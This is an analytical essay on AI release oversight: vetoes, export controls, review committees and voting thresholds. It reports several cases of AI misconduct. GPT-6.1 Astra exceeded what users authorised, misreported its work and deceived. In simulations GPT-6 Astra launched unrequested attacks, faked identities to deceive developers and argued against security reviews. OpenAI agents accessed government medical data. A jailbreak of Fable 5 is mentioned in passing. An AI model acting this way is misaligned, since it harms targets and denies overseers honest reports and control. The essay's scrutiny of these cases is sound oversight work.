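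In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them. The fullest account is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation in The New Yorker, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's summary of their article, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint board.

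Microsoft could do this because it already had the model and ran the search engine. It was like a developer in the unilateralist's curse, who holds a copy and can act without anyone's permission. A board can block a release only if everyone who holds a copy obeys the board, or if someone can stop those who don't.

Microsoft has changed its public account of its tests in India. In 2023 it said it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020 using "earlier models", as Semafor reported, which could be true even if it added GPT-4 later. Its spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Microsoft's use of the model is therefore well established, but the claim that OpenAI advised against it rests on The New Yorker's reporting.

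The missing review also came up in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed the model before the board evaluated it. She did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent, because the same process would have to work for more powerful models later. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, the AI company Musk founded.

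OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the test by chance. One of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three controversial changes to GPT-4, and that the director Helen Toner later learned it had approved only one. If so, the directors could not rely on what they heard about the joint board's decisions, and so could not tell when someone ignored the joint board.

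Musk's lawyer also claimed at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that the lawyer believed he would prove this, so it is only an allegation.

The arrangement between the two companies is still in place. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in September 2026 that a safety board staffed by both companies helps determine when models are safe to release, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft President Backs Deployment of AI Safety Evaluators* (2026). He did not say whether the board can now enforce a refusal.

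### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 when the US government objected. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular export. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

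The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that Amazon had found it and that it was supposed to give Fable's users the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that if the government applied this standard to every developer, new releases would more or less stop.

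Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right about the jailbreak because Anthropic and the government did not disclose the risks they later addressed together.

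Kessler's testimony also helps explain how the Commerce Department could act so fast. S&P Global (2026) reported that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but that an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval. Commerce could therefore cut off access on its own, while a company applying for a licence to restore it would normally have had to satisfy several departments.

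#### A doubtful power that worked anyway

Lawyers have questioned whether Commerce had the authority to do this. An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), sets out the two grounds the department gave. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order covered every foreign person in the world. The bureau had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

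Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines that last point. Users receive Fable's answers but never see its code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Commerce could reply that a rival can train an imitation on enough of those answers. But its rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States leave out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The essay calls the legal backing for the order "novel and uncertain".

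Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it from the first evening. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, and Commerce lifted it a week later.

#### The terms

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), his letter, which Reuters had seen, recorded that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

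Anthropic also added a filter to Fable 5 that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. When the filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Mythos 5 returned only to selected American organisations.

This is roughly what bargaining theory predicts when one side's fallback gets worse. Before the letter, Anthropic would still have had two models on sale if the talks failed, and afterwards it would have had none, so it had reason to accept terms it might have refused earlier. Those terms even covered models it hadn't built yet. It is unclear how much Anthropic conceded because of the order, though, since it had been testing Fable's safeguards with the government for weeks before the launch and may already have been doing some of what it promised.

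### Can a voluntary review work as a veto?

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, which it had been previewing to officials for a month. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the government's first such request to an American company before a release.

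OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the launch, but it had not expected to start with only about 20 partners and to need the government's approval for each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The difference between the launch OpenAI expected and the one Axios describes is the best available measure of what the request changed, but it is also the least certain part of the story. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which might mean asking for approval or just sending a list. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) quotes Altman as saying he didn't like "the government picking the customers", which suggests that OpenAI did more than send a list.

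The limited preview began on 26 June, and OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. That was formally correct, because nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait and the government's new system for reviewing models before release was also voluntary. But a request is harder to refuse when the person making it can punish refusal. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

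Whether the threat was enough to explain OpenAI's choice depends on how likely and how long a suspension seemed. If each day without a general release harmed OpenAI equally, whatever the cause, a 13-day delay was better than risking an 18-day suspension only if the chance of suspension was above 72%. However, OpenAI had to choose while Anthropic's models were still offline and nobody knew for how long. If it feared a 60-day suspension, a 22% chance was enough to justify the delay. A suspension would also have cut off customers who had already started to rely on the model, which is worse than making them wait.

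OpenAI might have agreed to a limited preview without any threat, though probably not one limited to 20 customers. Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible, according to The Information, and the officials had said they would support a wider launch unless further testing raised concerns. Developers also restrict releases for their own reasons, as Anthropic did that April when it shared an earlier Mythos model with a small group of partners so that they could secure important software.

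The two June episodes suggest that a voluntary review can work as a veto as long as companies believe the threat behind it. That threat depends partly on the legal argument about exports. If a court ruled that using a model remotely is not an export, a company would have much less to fear from declining a request like the one OpenAI received. Congress could strengthen the threat by passing the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would give Commerce explicit authority over remote access. Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear in late July whether the review system was truly voluntary.

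### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised, or for how it reported on its work. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reported that Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from giving up as soon as a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models but wasn't good enough at staying within bounds. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it was more prone to deception than earlier models.

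Jain gave the reasons for the decision but didn't say who made it. Under OpenAI's written rules, it could have been Altman, the chief executive, who has the final say on releases, or the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt them. The team behind the model could also have withdrawn it before either had to decide. If Altman made the decision, nobody used a veto in the strict sense, because he also had the power to approve the release. If the committee stopped a launch that he wanted, that would be strong evidence that it can block releases in practice.

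Only this episode of the four ended in a refusal, which applied to one version of GPT-6. OpenAI said it would keep building later versions on the same base model while it worked on the faults.

The public still had access to a risky model after the decision, because the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, stayed in service. On the day OpenAI announced the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra had carried out attacks nobody had asked for, and had done so more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to realise it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. The benefit of blocking GPT-6.1 therefore depends on how much worse it was than the version already in use. Jackson's report that GPT-6.1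 was more deceptive gives some reason to think the block helped, but OpenAI would have needed a separate decision to do anything about GPT-6 Astra.

### Who should make the decision?

Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to cancel the release, but that it should not have been the one to decide. A company has strong financial reasons to launch its best model, and some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. He also doubts OpenAI has earned this much trust. Its agents had accessed medical data held by the Australian government, and the company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks. Even if OpenAI stays careful, he argues, its competitors may not. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

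David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, takes the opposite view. According to CBS News, he said AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves, and that caution is warranted but the warnings are "becoming a panic". Others who oppose a slowdown argue restrictions would let China overtake the United States.

The cancellation helps Sacks's case a little, because OpenAI gave up a launch the day before its annual developer conference, apparently without anyone in government asking it to. But the company was under unusual scrutiny after a summer of incidents with its agents, so this one refusal is weak evidence of what it would do in a quieter year, or what a company trailing its rivals would do. The Indian test is evidence against relying on companies alone, because two of them designed a safety board and one apparently ignored it the following year.

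The suspension of Fable 5 exposed several problems with government control. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly made major policies through private letters to individual companies instead of open rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic made a similar complaint. It supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. It disagreed with Commerce about how officials used the power, so its position is closer to Jackson's than to Sacks's.

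Brad Smith suggested dividing the power among several holders. He told Bloomberg that governments may sometimes need an off-switch, but that he saw no reason to have only one when three or four were possible. Like extra signatures on a release, extra switches can stop more dangerous models but also more safe ones. They add little if every holder reads the same test report. The switches also have to work, and the joint board's apparently did not in 2022.

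### Deadlock, compromise and the status quo

None of these disputes became a long deadlock like the Antarctic commission's over its protected areas. Where two sides bargained, they reached a deal within three weeks. Anthropic and the government each had to find out what the other would accept while nobody could use Fable 5, much as participants in the bargaining experiments did while their money shrank.

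Restricted access was more common than refusal. On the example board, the most likely results were access for trusted partners and release with safeguards, and both happened in June. Mythos 5 became available again to selected organisations, GPT-5.6 was first released to about 20 partners, and Fable 5 returned to the public with an extra filter.

But OpenAI moved GPT-5.6 from trusted partners to the public in 13 days, whereas the board in the example would have stayed at partner access. Under unanimity, that board can't agree on anything wider, because Safety and Security already have what they like best. Its members never change their minds, while the officials had tied their support for a wider launch to the results of further tests. For the officials, the limited preview was a way to gain time and evidence, and it could succeed only if the tests could change their answer.

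The theory also assumes that the status quo holds until the veto players agree to change it. Microsoft and the Commerce Department each changed it alone, Microsoft by giving users access to GPT-4 and Commerce by cutting off their access to two models. In both cases, the other side had to respond after the fact. Anyone predicting the outcome of a release dispute should therefore check who can physically switch the model on or off before asking who has a vote.

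Four cases are too few to show how often any of this happens. Even if they were a random sample of disputes, seeing no lasting deadlock in four cases would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 53%, at the 95% confidence level. The sample is also far from random. The public heard about Fable 5 because customers lost access to it, about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had planned to launch it within weeks, and about the Indian test because former insiders talked to reporters and testified in court.

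Companies don't publish most of their internal reviews, so a model that a safety team quietly delayed or sent back for better safeguards would not appear in this record. Such cases could be common. The only glimpse of the joint board's routine work comes from Toner's discovery about GPT-4, which suggests that the board had approved one change out of three. The discovery became public only because the directors later fell out with Altman.

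## How do committees in hospitals, police forces and other companies review AI systems?

Since 2019, the police force for England's West Midlands has taken AI projects to a committee that includes outside experts and publishes most of its papers. Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, puts algorithms that might affect patients through a series of checks. Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board until most of its members resigned in 2022. Duke's committee approves tools for use. The other two bodies could only advise, though the police committee's advice sometimes worked much like a veto.

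### Checkpoints at a hospital

Under Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*, staff must register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care with the Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight programme. The rule covers models trained on data and formulas that doctors have agreed on from experience, so a team can't avoid review by arguing that its scoring formula isn't AI.

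The committee's co-chairs are the medical school's vice dean for data science and the chief quality officer of Duke's health technology division, according to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*. The chairs of subcommittees on regulation, evaluation and implementation are also members. They have different expertise, but all of them work for Duke.

Duke Health has checkpoints for a tool from design or purchase through testing, demonstration and deployment. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, describes the early phases. Developers first measure how well a model would have performed on past patients. In a "silent evaluation", the model then runs on new cases without guiding anyone's care.

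The committee can hold a tool back at each checkpoint. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* says the group "reviews, approves, and manages" predictive models, a description that leaves out how many members must agree. Repeating the checks is more useful than having more people sign one test report, because each phase produces new evidence. A model that did well on old records may fail on current patients if, for example, doctors have started ordering a key blood test earlier.

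Committees review more than a model's accuracy. Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists a training plan, screenshots of the interface and a fact sheet for users. It also lists a record of changes to things like the model's inputs, its recommended thresholds or the decisions it supports. If a model warns nurses when a patient's risk of sepsis passes 60%, lowering that threshold to 40% doesn't change the model itself, but the nurses will get more alarms and may start to ignore them.

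The reviewers may also require an institutional review board, which protects people who take part in research, to approve a protocol before anyone uses the tool on patients. That board then becomes a veto player for the tool. Duke's committee can require this second review only for the tools it thinks need it.

Duke also monitors tools after deployment, so its committee can learn that an approval was a mistake. This matters because withdrawing a system can require a new agreement, as on the example board, even when one member could have blocked its release.

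Mayo Clinic, another large American hospital group, relies partly on persuasion. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* describes its research on patients' concerns, its specialised advisory structures and its teaching on AI ethics, and presents them as ways to build a culture of safety rather than as traditional governance. This approach may reach developers while they can still easily change a design, but it depends on their willingness to listen.

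### A police committee with six answers

The West Midlands committee reviews projects from the force's Data Analytics Lab, which builds tools such as forecasts of who may reoffend. An elected Police and Crime Commissioner, who oversees the force, set up the committee. According to the Commissioner, it had 14 members and two officials from the Commissioner's office at one point. The members are volunteers with backgrounds in fields such as law, computer science, ethics and policing.

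*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of the committee's work. The researchers interviewed ten committee members, six people from the Lab and the police, and ten community representatives. Marion Oswald chaired the committee and Claire Paterson-Young was a member, so they were partly studying their own work. According to Northumbria University, Oswald led the research with colleagues from four universities. The study quotes some sharp criticism of the committee.

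The Lab sends papers in advance, presents its project and answers questions. The members then deliberate without the Lab and choose one of six responses:

- approve the project;
- approve it with minor amendments;
- approve it with major amendments;
- reject it;
- ask for more information;
- for work already in use, advise the police to continue or change course.

One member described the private session as a discussion in which people try to "tease out all of the arguments" and reflect them in the advice. That sounds more like summarising a discussion than counting votes. The advice is not binding, so the committee can manage without a precise voting rule, but a chief constable might still want to know whether eight or fourteen members supported a recommendation to proceed.

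The chief constable decides whether the police use a tool. The committee has no budget or powers of its own, which limits how far it can check what it is told. In West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Responses and Advice* (2020), a member asks for outside legal advice on a modern slavery project. The reply is that the police's own joint legal service has already advised, and that it isn't clear what a second opinion would add.

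### What happened to the projects

The committee's advice led to changes in several projects, and at least one project ended partly because of it:

| Project | The committee's concern or advice | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Most Serious Violence | Predictions too inaccurate | Project shelved |
| Offender management model | Stop-and-search data could introduce bias | Lab removed searches that had found nothing |
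| Chatbot for non-emergency calls | Callers should know it isn't a person and be able to reach one | Redesigned, now in use |
| Stalking algorithm | Too many people might be wrongly flagged or missed | Must return after more work |
| Database of indecent images | Supported, with a gentler approach to children who hold images of themselves | Presenter adopted the suggestion |

The first two cases come from Oswald and colleagues, and the others from the 2024/25 annual report of the committee, now called the West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel.

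Most Serious Violence was a national project that tried to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. Its developers reported an accuracy of 54%, and the committee repeatedly told them this wasn't good enough. The developers later found an error in their code, and the true accuracy was much lower. The committee had not found the error, but it helped to stop the tool by refusing to accept a weak result.

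Committee members asked whether any of the offender management model's inputs could indirectly reveal a person's ethnicity. In response, the Lab ran a statistical test and reported that they could not. The Lab removed the unsuccessful searches from the model, and a police interviewee said the model was no less accurate afterwards.

Approval with conditions seems to be common. The West Midlands data ethics committee advised the police to proceed with minor amendments on a vehicle theft model (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *Data Ethics Committee minutes and advice 08.02.23*, 2023). It gave the same advice on a violent crime model that came back to it repeatedly (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *EC Minutes and Advice*, 2022). In the annual report, the panel discusses five projects by name. It offered concerns or suggestions on four, told the fifth to return, and rejected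 none. But a panel reporting on its own year is likely to choose cases where its advice helped, so these examples can't give a reliable approval rate.

Counting the tools in use doesn't give one either. *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022) reports that the committee reviewed 18 projects between April 2019 and September 2020. In December 2025, West Midlands Police disclosed that it was using four machine learning models. The committee did not necessarily stop the others, since some projects only explored past data and the Lab abandoned some itself. *EC Minutes and Advice* (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2020) shows that the committee gave no advice on one abandoned project and praised the Lab for letting it go.

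#### When advice becomes permission

One police interviewee complained that nobody was using tools the Lab had built because people were waiting for permission, apparently from the committee. "That's just wrong", the interviewee said, because the chief constable makes the decisions. If this account is right, the committee had gained something close to a veto without any change in its rules, because officials treated its approval as necessary.

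The committee also influenced projects before it saw them. A member of the Lab said that when colleagues proposed an idea, the Lab sometimes warned them that it wasn't prepared to put the idea to the committee in those terms. Such ideas change before the committee can object, so its minutes don't show its full effect.

But a revised project can still have the same fault. One committee member said the Lab sometimes failed to understand an objection and made revisions that "don't necessarily address the problems". The number of projects that returned with amendments would therefore be a poor measure of how much the review improved them.

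#### What the committee missed

A 2022 evaluation found the offender model to be 92% accurate, but when the model flagged someone as likely to move on to very harmful crime, it was right only 38% of the time. The second figure is much lower because few offenders move on to such crime. The published error rates imply that about 54 in every 1,000 do. The model would correctly flag 41 of those 54 and wrongly flag 66 others.

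The model's precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, had fallen since the first tests. Oswald and colleagues found no mention of this in the minutes of the November 2022 meeting or any later one. Members may have discussed it without it being minuted, but the case shows how easily a committee can overlook a serious weakness when the headline number is good. The committee had by then added statisticians and data scientists, partly because earlier members had struggled with the technical papers.

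The Lab wanted to add data on people whom the police had suspected but not charged, partly to make the warnings more precise. In June 2024 some members still worried about the presumption of innocence and about how many more people the model would flag. The members also had to judge whether it was fair to use the data at all, so better test results could not settle the disagreement.

The committee also had trouble finding out how officers would use the tools. The projects were usually presented by data scientists, who didn't control what the police did with the results. According to West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024), the chair was still asking whether a senior police representative would attend future meetings. Once a tool was in use, the committee received updates irregularly. One member said of projects it had signed off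 on, "I don't think we really ever go back and see". Duke's monitoring is meant to provide this follow-up.

### What the public record leaves out

The West Midlands papers are unusually open, but an outsider can't use them to follow a project from advice to result. Oswald and colleagues found no public document that systematically showed whether the police had followed the committee's recommendations. The published papers also omit sensitive material.

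The advice can be hard to interpret. The committee sometimes gave one of its standard responses without explaining why, and Lab staff, who weren't in the room, had to work out the reasons from the minutes. A Lab interviewee recalled rare occasions when staff misunderstood the committee's concern and only later learned what it was.

The Lab can ask for corrections to the minutes, and one police interviewee described having to rewrite or refuse the committee's conclusions because the wording was inaccurate. These changes may well have made the record more accurate, but they also let the people under review influence the account of what the reviewers thought.

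In national guidance, the College of Policing now tells forces to document all their decisions about AI and the tools they considered. If forces do this and publish the records, it should be possible to count how often they impose conditions or reject a tool.

### What Axon's board could do when the company ignored it

Axon's ethics board had twelve members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. It could only advise, but for several years the company often took its advice. Axon kept facial recognition off its products and withdrew a tool for collecting social media data, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

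The board spent more than a year on a proposal to put Tasers on drones. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against a small pilot in which police would use such a drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls that a responsible pilot would need. This gave the company a fallback that the majority disliked but thought less dangerous than a pilot without those controls. The board was starting to write a public report on its reasoning when other events interrupted the work.

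On 2 June, days after a gunman killed children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced on Twitter that the company was "officially beginning development" of drones to stop school shootings. The drones would carry Tasers, be stationed in schools and other public places, and be linked to cameras and AI surveillance. Axon's ethics board had never reviewed this use. *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (The Markup, 2023) reports that the board's chair, Barry Friedman, said he had begged Smith to consult the board first, as its operating principles required.

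Smith argued that the idea might save lives and belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Friedman replied that consulting the board would have caused little delay because Axon would have nothing ready for a couple of years, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

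Nine members resigned on 6 June. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine must have supported it, unless the board's membership had changed since the vote. Members resigned because they objected to the much wider plan and to the way Axon had bypassed them, not only because they had lost an argument over drones.

A binding vote would have stopped the pilot, since eight of the twelve opposed it. It might not have stopped the announcement, which concerned a different product that Axon had not submitted to the board. To prevent the announcement, the board would have needed authority over what Axon could start developing or announce, as well as over the projects it chose to submit.

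Axon paused the programme, but it is hard to say how much the resignations contributed, because the announcement had also alarmed people outside the company. In January 2023 the former members published a report calling for accuracy and safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers and a human decision before any drone used force. But they no longer had inside knowledge of Axon's plans, which they had considered one of the main benefits of serving on the board.

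Axon announced a new advisory council in September 2022. An Axon executive vice president leads it, and it advises on a limited number of products each year. A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the council, and the old board's recommendations had disappeared from Axon's website. By then Axon had bought a military drone maker. It had not sold any Taser-armed drones but was still exploring the idea.

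## How should a release board's power to block be designed?

Axon's board only advised the company. A company that wants its release board to be able to block a release has to decide how many members it takes to do so, how long the block lasts, and who can overrule it.

### How much agreement to require

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock treat the choice of a voting rule as a tradeoff between the harm a group's decisions do to members who did not agree to them and the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. The harm falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and reaches zero at unanimity because nobody would consent to being harmed. The time and effort rise steeply near unanimity because every member can then hold out for a better deal.

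The best rule has the lowest total cost, so it depends on the type of decision. Buchanan and Tullock think a member should insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could seriously harm her. Their example is zoning boards, which may need nearly all the neighbours to agree before changing the permitted use of a piece of land.

This seems to favour near-unanimity for dangerous AI systems, but the argument depends on the people at risk being the ones who vote. Most of the people whom a release could harm have no seat on the board, so a unanimous vote doesn't show that they would consent. *The Rule of Unanimity* adds that people also lose out when they fail to take joint action that would have brought benefits. A release board therefore has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong and how bad each mistake would be.

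### Calculating the threshold

Suppose again that half of the systems a board sees are safe, and that each reviewer has an independent test that is right 80% of the time and votes according to the result. This time, a wrongful approval is 100 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. The board should then approve a system only if the odds that it is safe are better than 100 to 1.

The odds start at 1 to 1. Each approval multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each refusal divides them by 4, so a refusal cancels an approval. If a of the n reviewers approve, the odds are

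4^(a − (n − a)) = 4^(2a − n)

On a board of five, a 4–1 vote in favour gives odds of 4³ = 64 to 1, which is too low. A 5–0 vote gives 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, so the board needs all five approvals. On a board of nine, a 6–3 vote also gives 64 to 1 and a 7–2 vote gives 1,024 to 1, so seven approvals are enough. If a wrongful approval were only 50 times as bad as a wrongful block, odds of 64 to 1 would be enough, so the board of five would need four approvals and the board of nine would need six.

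| How many times worse a wrongful approval is | Approvals needed from five | Approvals needed from nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 to 64 | 4 | 6 |
| 64 to 1,024 | 5 | 7 |
| 1,024 to 16,384 | Even five are too few | 8 |
| 16,384 to 262,144 | Even five are too few | 9 |

The company doesn't need to estimate the costs precisely, because each voting rule is right for a wide range of costs. It can also reduce mistakes by enlarging the board. Requiring five approvals out of five and requiring seven out of nine both let through about 0.03% of dangerous systems, but the five-member board rejects 67% of safe ones and the nine-member board rejects 26%. A company that finds unanimity too restrictive should consider adding independent reviewers before it lowers the standard of evidence.

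List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, shows that in this kind of model, how strongly a vote counts as evidence depends only on the margin between the two sides, not the proportion in favour. A vote of 507 to 493 is stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 instead of 12. He argues that a rule meant to find the truth should specify a margin.

This affects how a board treats absences. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that a board can base its majority on all members or only on those present. Suppose the rule is three-quarters of those present, which means seven votes when all nine attend. If only three attend and all approve, the release passes, although the odds that the system is safe are just 64 to 1.

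List's version of the formula also includes how likely the system was to be safe before anyone voted. If 90% of the systems that reach the board are safe, the odds that a system is safe start at 9 to 1, and four approvals out of five are enough even when a wrongful approval is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block. A developer with a good record could reasonably face a lower threshold, as long as the board doesn't rely on the developer's own account of that record.

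Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, note that people often complain that rules requiring more than a simple majority are arbitrary and biased towards the status quo. A board can make its threshold less arbitrary by deriving it from stated estimates of the harm of releasing a dangerous system and the harm of withholding a safe one. The bias remains, but it is deliberate if the first harm is much greater.

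### When approvals prove less than they seem to

The calculation is very sensitive to shared evidence. If the chance that all five reviewers are unknowingly relying on the same test result is above about 1.5%, even a 5–0 vote no longer gives odds of 100 to 1. If that chance is 50%, the odds are less than 6 to 1. Before counting votes, a board should therefore ask each member which tests she relied on, and count members who relied on the same test as a single vote.

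The type of test matters too. If reviewers search for a fatal flaw, with a 20% chance of finding it if it exists and no false alarms, each clean search multiplies the odds of safety by only 1/0.8 = 1.25. Raising the odds above 100 to 1 would take 21 clean searches, so a board of five could never justify a release on this evidence alone. The company would need better searches, because changing the voting rule would not help.

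If the company doesn't know how accurate its reviewers are, the size of the group matters as well as the margin, as Romeijn and Atkinson find in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*. This makes sense because a 507–493 split suggests that the voters are hardly more accurate than a coin toss.

Strategic voting, which weakened unanimity when both mistakes were equally bad, causes no trouble here if the threshold fits the costs. If seven of nine approvals are needed, a reviewer's vote decides the outcome only when the other eight split 6–2. If her own test gave a warning, the odds that the system is safe are then 64 to 1, and she should refuse, as her test suggests. If the company instead requires all nine approvals as a precaution, her vote decides the outcome only when the other eight all approve. The odds are then 16,384 to 1 despite her warning, so she should approve. Requiring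 more agreement than the costs justify therefore gives reviewers a reason to disregard their own warnings.

### Releases that nobody can undo

A company that publishes a model's weights can't get them back, but if it hosts the model on its own servers, it can withdraw access later. Schuett and colleagues note that hosting also lets a company check who its customers are and restrict what they can do.

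This difference should affect the threshold. Suppose that publishing a dangerous model's weights would do 100 times as much harm as rejecting a safe model. Suppose also that if the company hosted the model instead, it would notice the harm and withdraw access after 5% of the damage. A wrongful approval would then do five times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, so a board of five would need four approvals instead of five. This holds only if the company monitors the service and is willing to switch it off.

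Irreversibility also makes waiting more valuable. Suppose nine reviewers vote 6–3 to publish a model's weights, which gives odds of 64 to 1 that the model is safe. The board can reject the release or order one more independent test and follow the result. If rejecting a safe model counts as a loss of 1, rejecting the release now has an expected loss of 0.98, and following the new test has an expected loss of 0.50. The test is worthwhile if the loss from delay is less than the difference, 0.48, which is about half the loss from permanently rejecting a safe model.

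For the hosted version, where a wrongful approval carries a loss of only 5, the same 6–3 vote is enough to approve. A warning from the extra test would lower the odds to 16 to 1, still above 5 to 1, so the test could not change the decision and waiting for it would waste time.

#### How the chance to wait changes votes

These calculations treat the board as a single decision-maker, but a group may handle the option to wait badly. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models a group that can start an irreversible project now or vote on it again later. Members know whether they would gain from the project today, but not whether they would in the next period.

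In the symmetric example, simple majority is best if the group must decide immediately. If the group can wait, the best rule requires roughly 64% to 67% of the votes. Under simple majority, members who would gain today may support a bad project because they expect the group to adopt it later anyway. Members who would lose today may block a good project in the hope that it passes later, when they might gain from it. A stricter rule weakens both incentives by making later approval less likely. In this model, even unanimity does better on average than simple majority when the group can wait.

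A safety board should not copy the 64–67% figure, because the voters in Messner and Polborn's model learn whether a project suits them personally, while safety reviewers learn whether a system is dangerous for everyone. But the incentives in the model could still affect a board whose members represent different departments, such as Product and Legal.

Messner and Polborn also find that the option to wait can leave a group worse off, even under the best fixed rule. This problem disappears if the group can use a lower threshold for the first vote and a higher one for the second. A release board has another reason to do this, because each new review gives a dangerous system another chance to be approved. However, they point out that someone can evade the higher threshold by presenting an old project as a new one. A developer could rename a rejected model, so the board would need to decide for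 itself what counts as a resubmission.

In *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2019) study repeated votes in which one option is irreversible. They find that setting the threshold too low can do much more harm than setting it too high. If voters expect the group to take the irreversible step soon anyway, they have little reason to hold out for a better long-term result, so the group may take it even when never doing so would have been better.

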